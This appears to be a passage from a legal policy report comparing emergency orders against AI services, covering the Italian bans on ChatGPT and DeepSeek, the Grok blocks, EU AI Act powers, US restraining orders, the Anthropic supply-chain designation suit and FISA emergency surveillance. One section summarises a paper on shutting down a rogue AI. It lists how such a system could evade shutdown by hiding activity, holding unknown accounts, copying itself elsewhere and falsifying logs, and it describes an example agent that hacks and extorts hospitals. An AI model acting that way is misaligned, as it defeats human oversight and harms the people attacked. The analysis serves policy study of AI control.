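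The board suspended the ban rather than revoking it and reserved the right to act urgently again. Lutnick did much the same when he withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models.

### The review that took three years

The Garante's investigation continued after the service returned. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court that heard OpenAI's appeal against the fine, set out most of the dates.

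| Date | Event | Days since the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | The president bans the processing | 0 |
| 8 April 2023 | The board ratifies the ban | 9 |
| 28 April 2023 | ChatGPT returns | 29 |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante formally accuses OpenAI of violations | 302 |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante decides on a €15 million fine | 583 |
| 21 March 2025 | The court suspends the fine during the appeal | 722 |
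| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the fine | 1,084 |

The full process took about 37 times as long as the ban, and it never produced a ruling on whether the ban was justified. The Garante announced the fine on 20 December 2024, saying that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open with users, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante also ordered a six-month publicity campaign. OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. The court accepted the first, that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction, and did not examine the other nine.

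The jurisdiction argument depended on the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which a company that has a base in the EU and handles data across borders is supervised for the whole Union by a lead authority, that of the country where it is based. OpenAI had no such base when ChatGPT launched, so every national authority could act. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its base. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations already complete by then. The court held that the Garante should have passed the whole case to Ireland because it had not yet made a final decision. Other national authorities had sent Ireland their OpenAI files, and PPC Land (2026) notes that only Italy continued to a final decision.

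The judgment therefore does not show whether Stanzione was right or wrong in March 2023. The Garante Privacy has since removed the decision on the fine from its website, and says the removal is temporary.

As a foreign company, OpenAI had 60 days to challenge the ban itself in court. ChatGPT was back in less than 30 days, and the court's history of the case mentions no such challenge.

A court challenge to the ban might not have helped in time. When OpenAI asked the Rome court to suspend the fine, the judge scheduled a hearing on 12 February 2025 and ruled on 21 March, 37 days later, which is longer than the entire ban lasted. A judge would probably move faster for a service that was offline than for a fine the company had not yet paid, but the Garante's orders set no deadline for a ruling.

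The conditions for lifting the ban caused a new dispute. OpenAI met the May deadline for the campaign with a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and notices in two daily papers. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not first obtained its agreement, which the April order required. The Garante's later fine covered both the failure to run the campaign and the alleged privacy violations that had led to the ban.

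### DeepSeek, which did not settle

In January 2025 the Garante acted even faster against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, with much less effect. The consumer group Altroconsumo had complained about how the service handled data, according to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. On 28 January the Garante sent questions to the two companies behind DeepSeek and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied the next day that they did not operate in Italy, had removed their app from Italian app stores and were not subject to the GDPR. On 30 January the Garante's full board banned them from processing the data of people in Italy.

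The stated danger was again to privacy. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek stored users' data in China, published its privacy policy only in English, had no representative in the EU and had not answered the main questions. The board called the ban urgent and "definitive" but imposed it pending the completion of an investigation. D'Ottavio takes this to mean that the ban lasts until DeepSeek fixes the problems. The ban has no end date, and because the full board issued it, nobody had to ratify it later.

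The companies behind DeepSeek had no offices in Europe that the Garante could easily reach. Longo reported in the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, that people could still use the website, as well as the app if they had already downloaded it. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers, but no Italian law let it require them to block a service over privacy violations. Such laws existed for pirated football and illegal betting.

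After one Italian authority had forbidden DeepSeek to process Italian users' data, another dealt with the company as an ordinary business. The competition and consumer regulator, AGCM (2025), was concerned that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about false answers. Its officials tried the chatbot in Italian on 10 December 2025, and it answered. Six days later the regulator accepted DeepSeek's promise to add warnings and terms of use in Italian within 90 days.

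Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), a summary of the authority's annual report published in July 2026, lists the DeepSeek ban without any sign that it has ended. It also describes an urgent ban on Amazon's Italian logistics company, which had kept records on the health, union activity and private lives of more than 1,800 workers at one site. The records were sensitive, but the danger was hardly sudden, since Amazon had collected them throughout people's employment and kept them for up to ten years afterwards. Article 58 does not require a sudden danger. Under the Garante's rules, urgency matters much more when its president wants to act alone than when the whole board acts.

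### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

The danger was more immediate in January 2026, when two governments blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. People were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Indonesia was the first country to block it, on 10 January, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). Two days earlier, xAI had limited image generation to paying subscribers while it worked on its safeguards. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026), Indonesia's communications ministry called such images a serious violation of human rights and dignity and demanded an explanation from Musk's social network X.

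On 11 January, Malaysia followed Indonesia in blocking Grok. Its communications regulator cited repeated misuse, including images of women and minors, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026). In *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*, experts told Ang (2026) that government action was probably inevitable because such images had become so easy to make. Each new image also harms someone immediately, and the victim cannot easily take it out of circulation. This harm is a better reason to act before a hearing than a missing privacy notice. But both governments blocked the whole chatbot when the problem was the images it produced.

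Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, two days after officials met representatives of X. The regulator said X "has confirmed" that the required safeguards were in place (Bernama, *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok*, 2026). It had also appointed solicitors to begin unspecified "legal proceedings", but restored access without waiting for a court (The Sun Malaysia, *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot*, 2026). Indonesia agreed to restore access on 31 January after X sent a written commitment. Ministry official Alexander Sabar called this the basis for further evaluation, "not the end of the monitoring process" (Marketech APAC, 2026). The state news agency ANTARA also reported that the restoration was conditional.

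| Order | Stated danger | Duration | What ended it | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Missing privacy information and legal basis, false data, no age checks | 29 days | OpenAI reported meeting seven conditions | None of the ban itself |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Data kept in China, poor privacy information, no cooperation | Apparently still in force in July 2026 | Nothing yet | None known |
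| Grok, Indonesia | Sexual images of real people without consent | About three weeks | A written commitment from X | None reported |
| Grok, Malaysia | Sexual images without consent, including of minors | 12 days | X's confirmation of new safeguards | None reported |

How long each order lasted seems to have depended mostly on how much the company wanted access to the market. OpenAI and X negotiated and were back within a month. DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it, and its ban remained formally in force even though its website was still online.

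### The three-month limit in Article 66

The GDPR limits how long some urgent orders can last, but neither Italian order was subject to that limit. Under Article 66, an exception to the one-stop shop, a national authority that is not in the lead may act immediately in exceptional circumstances to protect people in its own country. Its measure must have a stated end date within three months, and the authority must promptly give its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit.

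If the authority wants a lasting measure, it can ask the board for an urgent binding decision. The board then has two weeks to decide by simple majority. If nobody asks, the order expires. Article 66 does not expressly forbid a second order, so repeated renewal remains possible.

The board has ruled both for and against authorities that issued urgent orders. In May 2021 the Hamburg authority banned Facebook for three months from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. The board declined in July to order final measures, partly because Hamburg had not shown that they were urgent. In July 2023 Norway imposed a three-month ban on advertising that Meta based on tracking its users' behaviour. In October the board sided with Norway and told the Irish authority to impose a ban across the European Economic Area. The reviewers in both cases were fellow regulators, not judges, but they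 were independent of the authority that had issued the order.

Neither OpenAI in March 2023 nor DeepSeek in January 2025 had a recognised base in the EU, so neither had a lead authority, and the Garante needed no exception to act alone. It used only Article 58, which sets no maximum duration. Rather oddly, a foreign company with no European office can therefore face an urgent ban of unlimited length, while one with an office in Dublin faces three months at most. To ban ChatGPT urgently today, Italy would probably have to use Article 66.

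### National restrictions under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has its own procedure for AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It is slower than the Garante's but involves more reviewers. Under Article 79, a country's market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale, evaluates the system. If the system breaks the act's rules, the authority gives its operator at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the operator does not comply, the authority can provisionally ban or restrict the system in its country, and it must notify the Commission and the other member states.

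The EU's general rules on product checks normally give the operator at least ten working days to respond before any such order. An authority may skip this step in urgent cases, but it must then hear the operator as soon as possible and review its decision "promptly", a term the rules do not define.

Other national authorities and the Commission have three months from the notification to object. If none of them does, the ban counts as justified under the act and stays in force, whereas under Article 66 silence ends a ban. If someone objects, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the notification to decide. If the Commission upholds the ban, all member states must act against the system. Otherwise the country must withdraw the ban. For practices that the act prohibits outright, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, the two periods are 30 and 60 days.

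Article 80 deals with developers who avoid the strictest rules by classifying their own system as not high-risk. The national authority can check that classification, overrule it and require the developer to comply. If the developer refuses, the authority can impose the same kind of restrictions.

A company can challenge a national ban in that country's courts, which can refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. It can challenge a Commission decision directly in the EU's General Court. The AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office supervisory powers over chatbots like ChatGPT, which run on their developer's own general-purpose model, so the national procedure matters mainly for other systems.

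### The Commission's power over models

Article 93 is the closest European equivalent to the June 2026 order. It covers general-purpose models themselves, whichever products use them, and lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall one. Although the article calls this a request, a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first examine the model under Article 92, with independent experts if it wishes, and may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers binding commitments.

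Before asking a developer to reduce a risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the whole Union. The article does not repeat that condition for withdrawing a model, a much harsher step that the Commission only has to find "necessary and appropriate". The EU courts would still require a withdrawal to be proportionate, but the article ought to require the same serious and substantiated concern.

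Article 93 sets no review deadline or expiry date. The developer has the same right to be heard as companies under Article 79, including the exception for urgent cases. It has two months plus ten days to ask the General Court to annul a decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court's president suspends it, which can happen within days if necessary. To get a suspension, the developer has to show a plausible case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm. EU courts do not usually count financial loss as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. A large developer with a strong case against a withdrawal could therefore still have to keep its model offline for the year or more that a judgment takes.

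These articles began to apply on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on amendments that postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay these enforcement powers. National authorities can therefore restrict AI systems before most of the rules they would enforce take effect, and Article 80 has little use until the high-risk rules apply. No restriction under Articles 79 to 81 or Article 93 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

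The same agreement added AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent to the list of prohibited practices. If an EU country blocked a system for producing such images, as Grok did in January, other EU countries would have 30 days to object and the Commission would have 60 days to decide. That is still longer than either Asian block lasted.

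## Temporary restraining orders and the suit over Anthropic's supply-chain designation

American judges can also issue emergency orders, but under stricter time limits than Lutnick or the Garante had. A temporary restraining order bars someone from doing something for a few days, until both sides can argue in court. A government could request one to take an AI model offline, or a developer could request one to suspend a government order. Anthropic asked a court for emergency relief in March 2026, after the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

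### The fourteen-day limit

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs restraining orders in federal trial courts. A judge can issue one without notice to the other side, but only under the procedure in Rule 65(b):

1. The applicant swears to specific facts showing that it will suffer "immediate and irreparable injury" before the other side can respond.
2. The applicant's lawyer certifies in writing any efforts to notify the other side, and explains why the court should not require notice.
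3. The judge writes down the date and hour of the order, what the injury is, why it is irreparable, and why the other side got no notice.
4. The order expires after 14 days at most. The judge can extend it once, for up to the same length of time, if there is good cause. Any longer extension needs the other side's consent.
5. The other side can ask the judge to dissolve or change the order on two days' notice, or less if the judge allows it.
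6. The judge hears arguments on a preliminary injunction, which can last until the lawsuit ends, at the earliest possible time. If the applicant does not pursue the injunction, the judge must dissolve the restraining order.

A temporary restraining order lapses by default, so the side that wanted it has to act to keep it in force. Lutnick's export order, by contrast, stayed in force unless someone acted to end it. It lasted 18 days, and a restraining order would have needed an extension with written reasons to last that long.

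The U.S. Supreme Court enforced the time limit, which was then ten days, in two cases in 1974. In *Granny Goose Foods v. Teamsters*, a California state court had ordered a union to stop a strike in May 1970. The union moved the case to federal court, where the judge refused to dissolve the order but held no hearing on a preliminary injunction. When the union went on strike again six months later, the judge fined it $200,000 for contempt. The Supreme Court held that the order had expired long before the second strike, so the union had not violated it. The Court also rejected the employers' argument that the refusal to dissolve the order had turned it into a lasting injunction.

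In *Sampson v. Murray*, a probationary employee of the General Services Administration sued to stop her dismissal. The judge issued a temporary restraining order, then extended it with no end date until the official who had decided to dismiss her came to testify. The Supreme Court held that a restraining order kept in force beyond the time limit for such orders counts as a preliminary injunction. The government could therefore appeal, and the employee had to meet the stricter test for an injunction. She failed because lost wages and embarrassment are not normally irreparable harm.

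These rulings make it difficult to renew a restraining order repeatedly. To keep one going, a judge has to hold a hearing and justify an injunction. If the applicant lets the deadline pass without an injunction, the order no longer binds anyone.

### What an applicant has to show

The test for a preliminary injunction comes from a dispute over whales. Environmental groups sued the US Navy over sonar exercises off southern California, which they said harmed marine mammals. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court required an applicant to show four things:

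- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction;
- the balance of hardship between the two sides favours it;
- an injunction is in the public interest.

Judges generally use the same test for restraining orders. The Supreme Court said the mere possibility of irreparable harm, which the lower courts had accepted, was not enough. It then lifted the two exercise restrictions that the Navy had challenged, relying heavily on senior officers' statements about the training sailors needed. The Court added that military interests do not always prevail, but anyone who asks a judge to suspend a military decision has to pass a test that the Court set out while siding with the military.

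Rule 65(c) also requires the applicant to provide security, usually a bond, to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The judge sets the amount. The federal government is exempt, so if it persuaded a judge to order a model offline and later lost the case, the developer would have no bond to claim against. A court order obtained by the government is much easier to end than Lutnick's order was, but the developer would probably be no better compensated for lost sales.

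### When the government asks a court to stop a model

Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks for it. The rule only sets the procedure, so the government must also identify a law that the developer is breaking or about to break. When the government sued *The Progressive* in 1979 over an article about the hydrogen bomb, it relied on the Atomic Energy Act, and the judge issued a restraining order and then a preliminary injunction. Congress has not passed a comparable law for dangerous AI models.

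*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues published in October 2026, examined whether American officials could cut off electricity to stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. If private companies did not act voluntarily, the paper found, the realistic route to a shutdown would be through the courts, with the power grid "at best a weak backstop".

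They describe cutting the power as the last of six steps, because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the system | The developer or the firm running it | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that no human knows about |
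| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on computers the developer does not control |
| Shut down the facility | The data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force other companies to cut the site's network connections | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's landlord | Officials miss a connection, or lack a suitable and tested legal power |
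| Cut the power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

A court order would be most useful against a data centre operator that is unwilling to cooperate, though Colgan and colleagues warn that getting one would take time. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, starts extracting payments from them and feeds the firm false logs. The model's original developer controls neither the agent nor the hardware, so it cannot switch the agent off.

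Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a power shutdown could go wrong. Officials might struggle to find where the agent is running, and backup power could keep data centres going, as it did in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. It is also unclear what the law says at several points and which institution would have to act. People might not agree quickly enough that humans had lost control of the agent, especially if it was deceiving them. If the agent could copy itself elsewhere faster than officials could find it and order a shutdown, cutting the power would probably not work at all.

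Under Rule 65, a restraining order binds the parties to the case, their agents, and people acting together with them who know about the order. The government would therefore have to find out who was hosting the AI agent before it could name the right defendant. The rule would also require the government to swear to specific facts, which is hard if the AI agent has falsified the logs.

Most of these obstacles concern escaped systems. A court order against an ordinary hosted model would be much simpler to carry out, since Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by itself. The delay would come from preparing the evidence and finding a law to sue under. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. That criticism is fair for a system running on someone else's hardware, but for a model on its developer's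 own servers, the harder question is still who decides and on what evidence.

Private groups can also go to court. Nagle (2026) reports in *Just the Docs* that four nonprofits sued five leading AI companies in November 2026 to freeze the development of frontier models, citing cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Private plaintiffs are not exempt from giving security, and a freeze could cost the companies enormous sums, but the judge could still set a small bond.

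### How Anthropic became a supply-chain risk

The Department of War began using Claude in 2024. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company in July 2025. This history comes from the fullest public account of the dispute, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

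In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, saying Claude was not safe for either. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to the military and essential to it.

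Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted a directive for his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with it, effective immediately. He wrote that the decision was final. Anthropic received the formal letters, dated 3 March, on 4 March.

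This emergency order threatened Anthropic's sales to the government and, as Hegseth's post was worded, its business with any company that also worked for the military. It did not shut down a model, and the public could still use Claude.

Hegseth's letters relied on two statutes. As Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains, that sent the dispute to two courts:

- **10 U.S.C. § 3252** covers the department's national security systems. It concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. Anthropic could challenge this designation in an ordinary federal trial court, and it chose the one in northern California.
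- **41 U.S.C. § 4713**, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies to procurement across the federal government. Challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

### Twenty-three days to the first relief

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. In California it asked for an emergency preliminary injunction, and Judge Rita Lin granted one on 26 March. That was 17 days after Anthropic sued, 23 days after the formal designation and 27 days after Hegseth's post. In her later history of the case, Lin mentions no restraining order before the injunction.

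| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the designation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under both statutes | 0 |
| 9 March | Anthropic files in California and in the D.C. Circuit | 6 |
| 11 March | Anthropic asks the D.C. Circuit for an emergency stay | 8 |
| 26 March | Lin grants a preliminary injunction | 23 |
| 2 April | The injunction takes effect and the government appeals | 30 |
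| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay but speeds up the case | 36 |
| 19 May | The D.C. Circuit hears oral argument | 77 |
| 3 June | Hegseth refuses to reconsider the § 4713 designation | 92 |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims | 177 |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the government, 2–1 | 206 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing | 224 |

Lin suspended her injunction for seven days, so it did not take effect until day 30. An order issued by a judge without notice would have expired after 28 days at most, unless Anthropic agreed to a longer extension, but the department's order, which needed no judge's approval, was still fully in force at that point. Still, 17 days is quick for a federal court to take written arguments, hold a hearing and write a 43-page opinion. The Rome court took 37 days just to suspend OpenAI's fine.

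The delay was long enough to cause harm. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about continuing to work with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that it would lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the full measures stood.

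The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) restored the situation that existed before the posts of 27 February. It did not order the department to buy anything, and the department remained free to move to other AI suppliers by lawful means. Lin set Anthropic's security at $100. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay.

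But the ruling gave Anthropic relief from only half of the designation. Lin had no authority over § 4713, so the exclusion under that law continued. A senior Pentagon official said after the ruling that the ban still stood, as Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026) reported. Because the department had relied on two statutes with separate routes to court, Anthropic had to win under both to end the exclusion.

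### Was it retaliation?

In the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), Lin found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She reasoned that if the department was worried about the chain of command, it could just have stopped using Claude, but the measures went much further. The president's ban would have kept the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and Hegseth's would have cut off a contractor that used Claude in a customer service chatbot.

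In August Lin made the finding final. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same anyway. She relied heavily on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, which contained the government's entire written rationale. Michael wrote that the risk rose partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

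The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech but found that the speech had not caused the exclusion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential.

There is evidence for both views. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But Amodei had already criticised military uses of AI in a January essay and a 12 February interview, and the memo's complaint about the press is hard to explain if publicity played no part. Lin's finding is most persuasive for the broadest measures, because a disagreement over one military contract does not explain why the arts endowment had to stop using Claude.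 The contract dispute more plausibly explains the narrower measure that the D.C. Circuit was reviewing, which excluded Anthropic from the department's own supply chain.

The two statutes also define the risk differently. Lin read § 3252 as aimed at hostile saboteurs and found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The D.C. Circuit majority held that § 4713 requires only that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. It wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252.

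Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deliberate and deceptive subversion because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". She warned that, on the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). If they are right, a power that Congress wrote for compromised supply chains would clearly have expanded to a weaker case, that of a supplier that openly states what its product may not be used for.

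### The hearing that came afterwards

The department had skipped the advance notice that § 4713 normally requires, citing urgency. On 19 March it sent Anthropic its supporting materials, and Anthropic responded. On 3 June, 92 days after the designation, Hegseth refused to reconsider.

The D.C. Circuit considered that sufficient. The majority held that even if the department had been wrong to claim urgency, the mistake was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case and lost. It also held that the need for speed justified holding a hearing after the exclusion instead of before it.

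The harmless-error reasoning is rather weak. The official who reviewed the decision had also made it and had publicly called it final. If losing before that official proves that an earlier hearing would have made no difference, an agency can nearly always excuse its failure to hold one by rejecting the company's arguments later. Anthropic's case also lacked any outside finding against the company comparable to the grand jury's indictment of the banker in *Mallen*.

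Lin reached the opposite conclusion about the § 3252 designation. She held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to a hearing beforehand, that the government had shown no urgency, and that its procedural errors were not harmless. The department's timetable supports her, since it let staff keep using Claude for up to six months while they replaced it. The department may have needed that time to avoid disrupting military operations, but it could presumably have given Anthropic a week to respond without much added risk.

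### Did the judges defer?

A common objection to court review of emergency AI orders is that judges will defer to the government on national security, making the review meaningless. The D.C. Circuit's refusal of a stay on 8 April is good evidence for this. Courts decide stays on much the same four factors as injunctions, and they treat the government's interest and the public interest as one when the government is the opposing party. The D.C. Circuit (2026) accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. Lost income usually doesn't count as irreparable, and it didn't for the dismissed employee in *Sampson*, but Anthropic could not recover its losses from the government even if it won.

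The court then weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. It refused the stay without deciding whether the designation was lawful, although it described Anthropic's legal questions as novel and difficult. Because the government's interest was so weighty, a company with a serious case stayed excluded for months. The court did limit the delay by scheduling oral argument for 41 days later, though the decision took another four months.

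Lin's rulings are evidence against the objection. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she compared its stated fear of sabotage with its behaviour, which does not require military expertise. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, government agencies were working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin concluded that officials who really feared sabotage would not have done these things.

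In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government, agreed with her that invoking national security cannot end judicial review. His argument is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Lin's orders always allowed, but a weaker reason for barring Anthropic from the rest of the government.

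The courts' deference to the government therefore varied with the judge, the statute and the stage of the case. Courts deferred most when asked to suspend the order before a full decision, which is when a developer whose model has been shut down most needs help. A shutdown would harm the developer and its users more than this designation did, which might persuade a court to suspend it, but the government would also claim a greater danger.

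### Did the judges understand the technology?

Another objection is that judges lack the technical knowledge to review such orders. One important technical question in the case was whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the military was using it. Michael's memo warned of backdoors and of Anthropic disabling the model during an operation.

Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model deployed on the department's systems. A deployed model does not change by itself, and updating it means replacing it with a newly trained one, which the department and cloud providers test first. The government offered nothing to rebut this, and by August it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The ordinary exchange of evidence had resolved the technical question, and Lin could see without special training that the government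 no longer disputed it.

When the D.C. Circuit refused the stay in April, it told both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. At the argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot use systems "trapped in amber".

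The two courts seem to have agreed on most of the technical facts, but they disagreed about what followed from them. The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's influence over future versions as a risk the secretary could act on. Lin pointed out that the government had never explained why testing each version before use would not be enough. Lin handled the evidence better, because every AI developer shapes its next model, so that fact alone cannot show why one developer is a special risk.

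Neither court had to decide how dangerous a model's abilities were. In a dispute like the one over Fable 5, a judge would probably hear qualified experts contradict each other within days. Federal judges can appoint their own expert, but they rarely do, and finding one independent of both the government and the leading AI companies could take longer than the 14 days a restraining order lasts.

### The position in late 2026

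Anthropic has won in California, where Lin's August judgment set aside the § 3252 designation, but it has lost in Washington, and the § 4713 exclusion remained in force. In August, the government's appeal against the preliminary injunction was on hold by agreement until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses this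 ruling too, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under an order it issued in March without a prior hearing.

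## Emergency surveillance under FISA

Anthropic had to persuade judges to suspend its supply-chain designation, which stayed in force while they considered the request. American surveillance law puts that burden on the government instead. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), investigators who want to tap a suspected spy's phone in the United States normally need an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize the tap without one, but it has to stop within seven days unless a judge approves it.

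### How the procedure works

Section 1805(e) of Title 50, in the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, sets out the steps:

1. The Attorney General reasonably determines that there is an emergency, meaning that the surveillance has to begin before investigators could get an order with due diligence. The Attorney General must also reasonably determine that the facts would justify an ordinary order.
2. On authorising the surveillance, the Attorney General informs a judge of the court, personally or through a deputy.
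3. The Attorney General submits a full application as soon as practicable, and no more than seven days after the authorisation.
4. If no judge has approved the surveillance, it ends when investigators have what they wanted, when a judge refuses the application, or seven days after the authorisation, whichever comes first.
5. If no approval ever comes, the government may not use what it collected as evidence in any court, agency or legislative proceeding. Federal officers also may not use information about a US citizen or permanent resident in any other way without that person's consent. The Attorney General can make an exception if the information points to a threat of death or serious injury.

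An ordinary FISA order requires probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. *Statement of Associate Deputy Attorney General David S. Kris* (2002) explains that, for an American suspected of terrorism, the government must show probable cause that the person is knowingly engaged in international terrorism, or preparing for it, on behalf of a foreign power. The same standard applies in an emergency, although the judge sees the evidence only after surveillance has begun.

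This is probably the procedure's best protection against being used for weaker cases. An official who uses it because a case is too weak for the ordinary procedure will have to defend the same case to a judge within a week. But the definition of an emergency is looser. It requires urgency, not danger to anyone, so the chance to overhear one useful conversation could be enough.

If the Justice Department misses its deadline to apply, or the judge hasn't ruled by the seventh day, investigators must stop the surveillance. The time limits for applying and for the surveillance both run from the Attorney General's authorisation, so if the department files on the last day, the judge has almost no time to approve the application. The section doesn't expressly forbid a second emergency authorisation against the same target, but the Attorney General would have to notify a judge again and submit another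 application.

The ban on using the material removes much of the reason to act early on a weak case, because the government can lose what it gained. But while information about foreigners who are not permanent residents can't become evidence, intelligence officers may still use it in their own work. The Attorney General, who authorised the surveillance that failed to win approval, is also responsible for checking that officials obey the ban.

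In 2015, Congress set a stricter condition for a related emergency. When a foreigner whom an intelligence agency is lawfully monitoring abroad enters the United States, the agency's head may let the monitoring continue for up to 72 hours, but only after determining that a gap would threaten someone's life or risk serious injury. The monitoring must end sooner if that threat passes. Section 1805(e) does not require surveillance to end when the danger does.

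### From 24 hours to seven days

Congress set the original time limit at 24 hours in *Public Law 95-511* (1978). When it extended FISA to physical searches in 1994, it gave the Attorney General a matching emergency power with the same limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1994-2006*.

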